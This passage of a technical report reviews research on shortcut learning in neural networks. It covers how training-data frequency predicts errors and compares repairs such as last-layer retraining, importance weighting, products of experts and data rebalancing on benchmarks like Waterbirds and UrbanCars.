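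Frequency can predict errors poorly even when all the training data is known. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), networks learned SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into sequences of actions. How often a command's words occurred, separately or together, was only weakly associated with whether the network translated it correctly. A measure based on the geometry of the network's internal features predicted this better, which fits the earlier finding that overlapping features can interfere with one another.

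### Verbs, nouns and a popularity bonus

Actions are a harder test than objects because the same action can look different with each object. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) studied EgoVLPv2, a 2023 model that matches text with first-person videos. They counted how often verbs, nouns and pairs such as "cut onion" occurred in its training data, then tested it on kitchen videos.

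| Action in the query | Score when searching for videos |
|---|---|
| Pair seen in training | 24.3 |
| Both words seen, but never as a pair | 14.9 |
| At least one word never seen | 15.0 |

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant videos rank nearer the top. Pairs whose words appeared in training only separately scored no better than pairs with one word missing from training, unlike in Wiedemer and colleagues' results for objects. Among pairs seen in training, a tenfold increase in a pair's frequency went with a score about 7 points higher, after allowing for the frequency of each word. The frequencies of the pair and its two words together accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores.

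Even with a higher score, the model used both words but relied much more on the noun than on the verb. Guo and Wray changed one word at a time and measured how much the match with the video weakened. Replacing the noun ("cut onion" to "cut tomato") weakened it by 0.222 on average, while replacing the verb ("cut onion" to "wash onion") weakened it by only 0.092. For more common pairs, the noun's effect was larger and the verb's was slightly smaller.

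The benchmark does little to discourage this, because it gives partial credit for a matching noun and for a matching verb separately.

In another experiment, Guo and Wray trained a small add-on that, without access to the video, raised or lowered each caption's score according to how often its words and their pairing occurred in the training data. On the task of finding captions for videos, it raised the overall score from 32.9 to 33.7 but lowered the score on unseen pairs from 26.1 to 24.5. Unseen pairs made up only 7% of the test, so favoring familiar captions improved the average even though it hurt rare cases.

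### Which cue vision-language and language models use

If a model relies on a contextual cue, hiding the main evidence may leave its answers unchanged. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports a test in which models answered questions about pictures they were not given. They averaged more than 95% on ordinary questions, because the things mentioned in the text usually occur together. They did much worse on questions about deliberately unusual images.

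A score of 95% without the picture shows that the text is enough to answer the question. The models may still use the picture when they have it, since one cue's influence can be hard to detect when other cues agree with it, as with Alavi's eight marks. To tell whether they do, we need cases where the picture contradicts the text.

Qu and Xie found a related pattern in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that connects CLIP to a language model. When the right answer to a question was "yes", the model was more likely to answer correctly if the things in the question often occurred together in the training captions. They conclude that the model tends to say "yes" to questions about these familiar combinations whatever the image shows. That is plausible, but the decisive test would use questions about familiar combinations where the right answer is "no".

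Shortcuts can also go unnoticed because the test data contains them too. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that networks could recognise some classes from only about 5% of the spatial frequencies in each image (the coarse and fine patterns of light and dark that make it up). These frequencies mostly corresponded to texture. Relying on them didn't hurt performance on new photographs with similar textures, but it did on drawings and cartoons. The networks were trained only on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show how much web-scale models depend on shortcuts.

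The experiments with GPT-2 and BLOOM are weak evidence about the language models of 2026. Neither experiment varied the number of agreeing cues while keeping the right answer fixed. The news-report test described earlier, with independent and copied reports, would do this without needing access to the training data.

### From pairs to ten cues

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count what is in it. Open datasets may be a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency rankings of facts were similar across five text collections, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Qu and Xie's counts from LAION also predicted the accuracy of a version of LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. Nobody has shown that this works for larger combinations, where small differences between collections could matter more.

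The effect of frequency is also hard to separate from that of difficulty. PMI corrects for how common each word is, but two things that seldom occur together may also be hard to recognise together, because one usually hides the other or the scene is confusing. Pasting objects into photographs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an out-of-place object may itself be distracting.

The largest gap is between pairs and the combinations of many cues that this report is about. Qu and Xie's vocabulary has 21,718 words. If each of 400 million captions contained ten of them, the captions could cover the following numbers of combinations.

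| Words in the combination | Possible combinations | Occurrences in the captions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 236 million | 18 billion |
| 3 | 1.7 trillion | 48 billion |
| 10 | about 6 × 10³⁶ | 400 million |

Each pair would appear about 76 times on average, but at least 97% of the possible triples would be absent. The shortage is less severe than it appears in the table, because most possible combinations make no sense and no one will photograph them. But no realistic amount of data could cover sets of ten individually.

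When Qu and Xie ranked the generated scenes by the PMI of the chosen pair, accuracy differed by 14 points between the top and bottom 5%. When they ranked the scenes by the average PMI of all the pairs in the caption, the difference was 18 points. This increase would follow if several surrounding objects influence CLIP more than one does, but the two rankings also select different images. A cleaner test would keep the same cow in every picture and add beach objects one at a time.

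## Attempts at repair and what they show about the cause

A network that neglects a cue may never have learned to detect it, or it may detect the cue but give it too little weight. Both problems produce errors that look the same, but they need different repairs, so a repair that works is evidence about the cause.

### Retraining only the last layer

In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes weighted sums of those numbers. New weights in the last layer should be enough to bring a neglected cue into use if the earlier layers already detect it, but they can't help otherwise.

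Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a repair called deep feature reweighting (DFR). They trained a network normally, froze every layer except the last, and fitted a new last layer to a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. The shortcut doesn't predict the label in that set, so using it wouldn't make the new layer more accurate.

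They also checked directly what ordinary training had taught the networks. They made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images, and trained a network pretrained on ImageNet on each version. They then tested the networks on full pictures and on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy on full pictures | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
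|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on grey about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had the information needed to identify the bird, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a full picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The artificial marks on cats and dogs had similarly additive effects.

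ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so these networks may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a similar test without pretraining, on images called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is an easy shortcut. The bottom half always identifies the label but is harder to read. Depending on the version, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

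When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new linear classifier using the network's frozen features could identify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on bottom halves alone. When the top half matched in every training image, the original networks relied on it completely and had 0% accuracy on their worst group. A new classifier could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks.

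### When the cue is missing from the network

The failure with cars and trucks fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training can make a redundant cue harder to decode than it was before. It also suggests that this happens when the neglected cue is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the network can fit the training data without it.

Alavi's experiments let us estimate how much of a failure can be repaired by training only the last layer. The method, PEEL, edits the training pictures to randomize chosen shortcuts, for example by pasting each bird onto a random background. One version trains the whole network on the edited pictures, and another trains only the last layer. The last column shows how much of the full improvement came from training the last layer alone.

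| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained | Share from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93% |
| Birds with a watermark | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 92% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 68% |
| Cats and dogs with four marks | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% | 27% |

The networks in the first three rows were pretrained on ImageNet, and most of their failure came from how they used what they had learned. The cat and dog network, which started from random weights, had features that contained little usable information about the animal.

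The Dominoes networks usually learned the harder cue without pretraining, which counts against pretraining as the explanation for this difference. Another possible reason is that the four marks together leave few errors for a network to fix by learning the animal. A majority vote of the marks, with a guess when they tie, is wrong on only about 0.7% of images, or 58 of the 8,000 in the training set, and a network can memorise that many. But in one version of Dominoes the shortcut was wrong only 1% of the time, and the networks still learned the other cue. The difficulty of recognising the animal probably matters too, since even a network trained with all four marks randomised got only about 73% of the cats and dogs right.

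Better pretraining reduces the problem but hasn't removed it. On the birds with a watermark, Alavi compared six pretrained networks after ordinary further training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 54.7% for the smallest to 85.4% for the largest, a version of CLIP. Retraining on edited pictures raised all six to between 97.1% and 99.4%, so even the best network had been relying on avoidable shortcuts.

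### Balanced data or a new last layer?

Retraining the last layer changes both the layer and the data, and either could have caused the improvement. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the repair had seemed to work even when the new data was unbalanced.

The first suspected cause was neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training examples of a class shrink towards their average. New examples would not collapse this way, so they might help the last layer separate the classes better. The experiments did not support this idea, because on four benchmarks the networks did not seem to collapse within the usual length of training.

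The balance of the new data explained the results much better. Retraining the last layer did not improve on ordinary training when the new data had the same mix of groups as the training set, but it improved on it greatly when the mix was more even. Hill and colleagues also compared retrained last layers with whole networks trained in the ordinary way, matching the amount and balance of the data. The worst-group accuracies of the two methods were correlated at above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

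This means that the last layer learned the wrong weights because its training data was unbalanced, not because of a problem specific to that layer. It does not undermine Kirichenko and colleagues' evidence about what networks learn, because a new last layer can only use cues that the frozen features contain.

Some repairs seem to work without anyone labelling the groups. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer on new data, and gives each example a weight proportional to

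e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the right answer, and γ is a setting. The formula also adjusts for class size. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 86 times as much as one in the same class with p = 0.99. The exceptions to a shortcut tend to have low p, so AFR balances the groups without knowing what they are, as Hill and colleagues showed.

The method needs examples that the network hasn't memorised. Once the network has fitted an exception in its training set, p might be 0.99 for the exception and 0.999 for a common example, and the exception then counts only 5% more than the common one.

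Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) found the same limit in *ShortcutProbe*. Their method looks for directions in a network's features that make it give the same answer for examples of different classes. It then retrains the last layer to classify correctly from the full features and incorrectly from those directions alone. On Waterbirds, this barely helped when the examples came from the training set, because the network already classified most of them correctly. It helped considerably with fewer, unseen examples.

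On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0%. But DFR reached 72.7% on the same unseen data, although Zheng and colleagues gave it only class labels. Most of the gain therefore did not require searching for shortcuts. Random directions also helped somewhat, so the improvement is weak evidence that ShortcutProbe had found the cues responsible.

### Why extra weight can wear off

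Developers often have no balanced data, so they make the rare training examples count more in the loss. Suppose a shortcut matches the label in 4,750 training examples and contradicts it in 250. If each exception counts 19 times, then at the start of training the exceptions push the network away from the shortcut as strongly as the other examples push it towards the shortcut, and the two effects cancel.

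This balance doesn't last if the network can memorise examples. The extra weight equally strengthens the push on the reliable cue and on each exception's accidental details, so the network memorises the exceptions sooner. If it fits examples mainly through such details, an exception's error eventually falls to about one nineteenth of a common example's, which cancels the extra weight.

| Stage of training | Error per common example | Error per exception | Pull from common examples | Weighted pull from exceptions |
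|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| Late | 0.019 | 0.001 | 90 | 5 |

Late in training, the ratio of the pulls is 19 to 1, the same as if the exceptions had no extra weight. The network then starts to learn the shortcut after all.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that weights changed what networks learned early on, but the effect faded as training continued. An L2 penalty restored part of it. The theory of max-margin classifiers gives the same result for linear models that can fit all their training data, because multiplying an example's loss by 19 doesn't change the margin that a max-margin classifier must give it.

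The table also shows what can preserve the effect. Early stopping ends training while the errors are still close to their starting values. A strong L2 penalty keeps them there, because memorising many separate patterns takes large weights. If the network instead trains on a balanced subset of all 250 exceptions and only 250 common examples, it memorises both at the same rate and the pulls stay equal until training ends. Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked in large networks where extra weight had failed, but in this example it leaves out 90% of the training data.

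Fitting every example exactly can also give a single error a large influence. In Alavi's simplified linear model, an editing tool occasionally damages the reliable cue while keeping the old label. When the remaining shortcuts never failed in training, one such mistake among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps, just as the model fitted the bad example. An L2 penalty let the model tolerate a limited number of mistakes.

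### Making a second model use other cues

An ensemble can recover neglected cues only if its members learn different ones, as they do in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of evenly matched cues. Averaging many of the Dominoes networks that scored 0% would not help, because they all relied on the same shortcut, the top half of the image.

Some methods therefore train the members to rely on different cues. In a product of experts, developers first train a model that relies on the shortcut. They freeze it, add its log-odds to those of a second model, and train the second model so that the sum predicts the correct label. They then use only the second model on new inputs.

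This method uses gradient starvation deliberately, because the first model removes the error that the shortcut can explain. Suppose the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the first model gives log-odds of 4 to the answer the shortcut indicates. When the second model starts learning, the error is 1.8% on examples where the shortcut is right and 98.2% on the exceptions. The exceptions are 5% of the data but contribute 74% of the second model's initial gradient.

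Alavi tested a product of experts with BERT, an older language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer "yes" because the two sentences share words. On test pairs where shared words mislead, ordinary training got 20.0% right. The product of experts got 58.5% right when its first model used hand-written measures of word overlap, but only 29.3% when the first model was a weak learner that had to find its own shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 84.6% to 83.3% and 82.5% respectively.

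The method therefore works much better when someone can say which shortcut the first model should learn. Li's repair for UrbanCars also requires knowing the shortcut types. It is an ensemble of last layers that share the same features, and each layer is trained against a different known type.

### Removing, repeating and simulating examples

Fazla and Hashemi use a similar pair of networks to choose training data. The first network gives extra weight to examples it already fits well, so it learns mostly the shortcut, and the second learns what the first leaves unexplained. They then add up each example's loss over training in each network, which gives one difficulty score for the shortcut and another for the reliable cue. This sum is a substitute for Feldman's memorisation score that takes less computation.

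Two scores are useful because selecting examples by overall difficulty would mix up unusual birds with unusual backgrounds. An ordinary waterbird on land is difficult for a network that relies on the background, even though the bird itself may be easy to recognise.

Fazla and Hashemi trained an ordinary network on the 10% of Waterbirds that their method selected, and report an 11.33% improvement in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training. The selection contains about 480 images. The full training set has 240 birds on the wrong background, so they could make up to half of the selection, compared with 5% of the full set. We would expect this improvement if the common examples had outweighed the rare ones in ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether the network learned new cues or used existing ones better.

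In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite approach on language models, adding more of the difficult material. Their theory concerns a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This simplified model learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. They prove that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that takes more computation, spreads learning more evenly across features, and then look for a way to get a similar effect with less.

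One method is to train a small model briefly, record how its loss on each example changes, and divide the examples into two groups. The group with the higher loss contains examples that the model learns late. The next step is to show these examples more often to the model being improved, or to add altered versions of them. On mathematical problems, this improved the accuracy of several small language models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, by up to 18% in relative terms, which would take a model from 30% to about 35%.

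The result is only indirectly relevant to cases where many correlated cues agree. An example may be slow to learn because it requires a cue the model neglects, or because it is long, unusual or wrongly labelled. The accuracy gains also don't show which cues the models used before and after the repair.

If the training data contains too few rare cases to repeat, researchers can try to generate more. *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes adding simulated extremes to the training data of AI weather models. It also suggests using training methods from extreme-value statistics and combining AI with physics-based models, but it reports no tests of any of these three proposals.

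In Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment, a network trained on no strong storms from one ocean basin could still predict them there if it had been trained on strong storms from elsewhere. This gives some reason to hope that realistic enough simulated storms would help too. A direct test would be to add simulated strong storms to the training set from which Sun and colleagues removed the real ones. Success would not show that the network had learned the right physical relationships, because it might also have learned the simulator's errors.

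### What each method knew about UrbanCars

A method can't always identify the shortcut from training data alone. When two cues agree with the label equally often, either could be the one that determines the correct answer. On inputs where the cues disagree, these two interpretations require opposite answers, and Alavi proves that any classifier's accuracies under them add up to 100%. A method that does well under one must therefore do badly under the other, so it needs further information or a fortunate assumption to follow the intended cue.

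Alavi's comparison on UrbanCars shows how much this information matters. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | What it had besides the training images and labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 20.0% |
| SPARE | Nothing | 22.9% or 32.3%, depending on settings |
| CSI | A pretrained model to check its edits | 24.0%, or 28.3% after changes |
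| EIIL | Nothing | 25.1% |
| Sebra | Nothing | 60.3% |
| JTT | Group labels for validation images | 71.2% |
| GroupDRO | Group labels for training and validation images | 80.5% |
| DFR | Group labels for validation images | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | Class labels for balanced validation images | 88.5% |
| PEEL | A hand-written list of exact edits | 94.1% |

GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever group of training examples currently has the highest loss. SPARE and EIIL try to infer the groups from how a network behaves early in training. JTT gives extra weight to examples that an early version of the network got wrong. CSI trains another network to find edits that change the classifier's answer.

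ShortcutProbe reached 88.5% without group labels, but it still relied on data deliberately balanced to include the rare cases. It retrained the last layer on data from half of the balanced validation set. That half has 500 images, and about 125 of them show both a misleading background and a misleading object, compared with 20 such images in the whole training set.

Results on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which breed and location are correlated, support this explanation. Alavi had to take the validation images from the training set, so they had the same imbalance. ShortcutProbe did no better than ordinary training. It scored 55.1% on one version and 32.7% on a harder one, while ordinary training scored 55.1% and 34.1%. DFR, which used group labels to balance the images, scored 71.9% and 44.1%.

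PEEL had the most direct help, because its list of edits included swapping the background and the nearby object, the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. These edits were exact because UrbanCars pictures are made of separate layers. PEEL measured how much each edit changed the network's output, then retrained the network on pictures with both shortcuts randomised. The list also contained a decoy edit that replaced the car itself, and a check for damaged labels rejected it.

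Another version of PEEL had no list and instead used other AI models to describe the network's mistakes, suggest possible shortcuts and edit the pictures. In this version, removing the shortcuts was harder than finding them. It correctly identified both the background and the object as possible shortcuts, but reached only 72.0%, mainly because the edits often failed to change the background.

Alavi developed the winning method and did not tune the competing ones, so some of them might do better with tuning. Sebra's 60.3% also shows that substantial progress is possible without extra information, although its results varied widely between runs.

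### Repairing one shortcut at a time

In Alavi's comparison, JTT produced the Whac-A-Mole effect that Li had described. The accuracy drop when only the background misleads shrank from 8.3 points to 1.2, but the drop when only the object misleads grew from 10.1 points to 16.4.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the JTT network relied more on the object. Swapping the object changed 18.0% of the ordinary network's answers but only 13.7% of the JTT network's. That measure is crude, but it suggests that the JTT network no longer benefited from the matching background, as in the bird experiment.

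The effect can be much larger when there are more cues. Alavi also trained a network on the eight-mark photographs with four marks randomised. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% across all the combinations in which only some of the other four marks misled. Worst-group accuracy remained at zero. A developer who tested only the four repaired marks would have seen 100% accuracy however those marks were set.

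### Repairs that remove useful evidence

These repairs are mainly designed for misdirection, where the model should ideally ignore the shortcuts. Ignoring them can lower overall accuracy if they are informative. With four marks on the cat and dog photographs, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 71.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 99.2% to 73.4%. On CheXpert, ShortcutProbe lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 79.0%.

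When a model under-responds, making it ignore cues would worsen the error, but the balanced data used in the repair is still useful. In the example of eight separate warning signs, the hospital could freeze a network's earlier layers and retrain the last one on equal numbers of patients with each number of signs from zero to eight. If predictions for patients with eight signs rose from 9% towards 95%, the network had already been detecting the neglected signs before retraining; if they stayed low, it probably had not learned to detect them.

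The hospital would have to choose patients by their signs alone, which leaves the risk at each number of signs unchanged. Balancing emergencies against other cases changes that risk. If 2% of all patients are emergencies, making them half of the training set adds 3.9 to the log-odds of every prediction. A patient with three signs, whose true risk is 12%, would then get a prediction of 87% until someone subtracted the 3.9.
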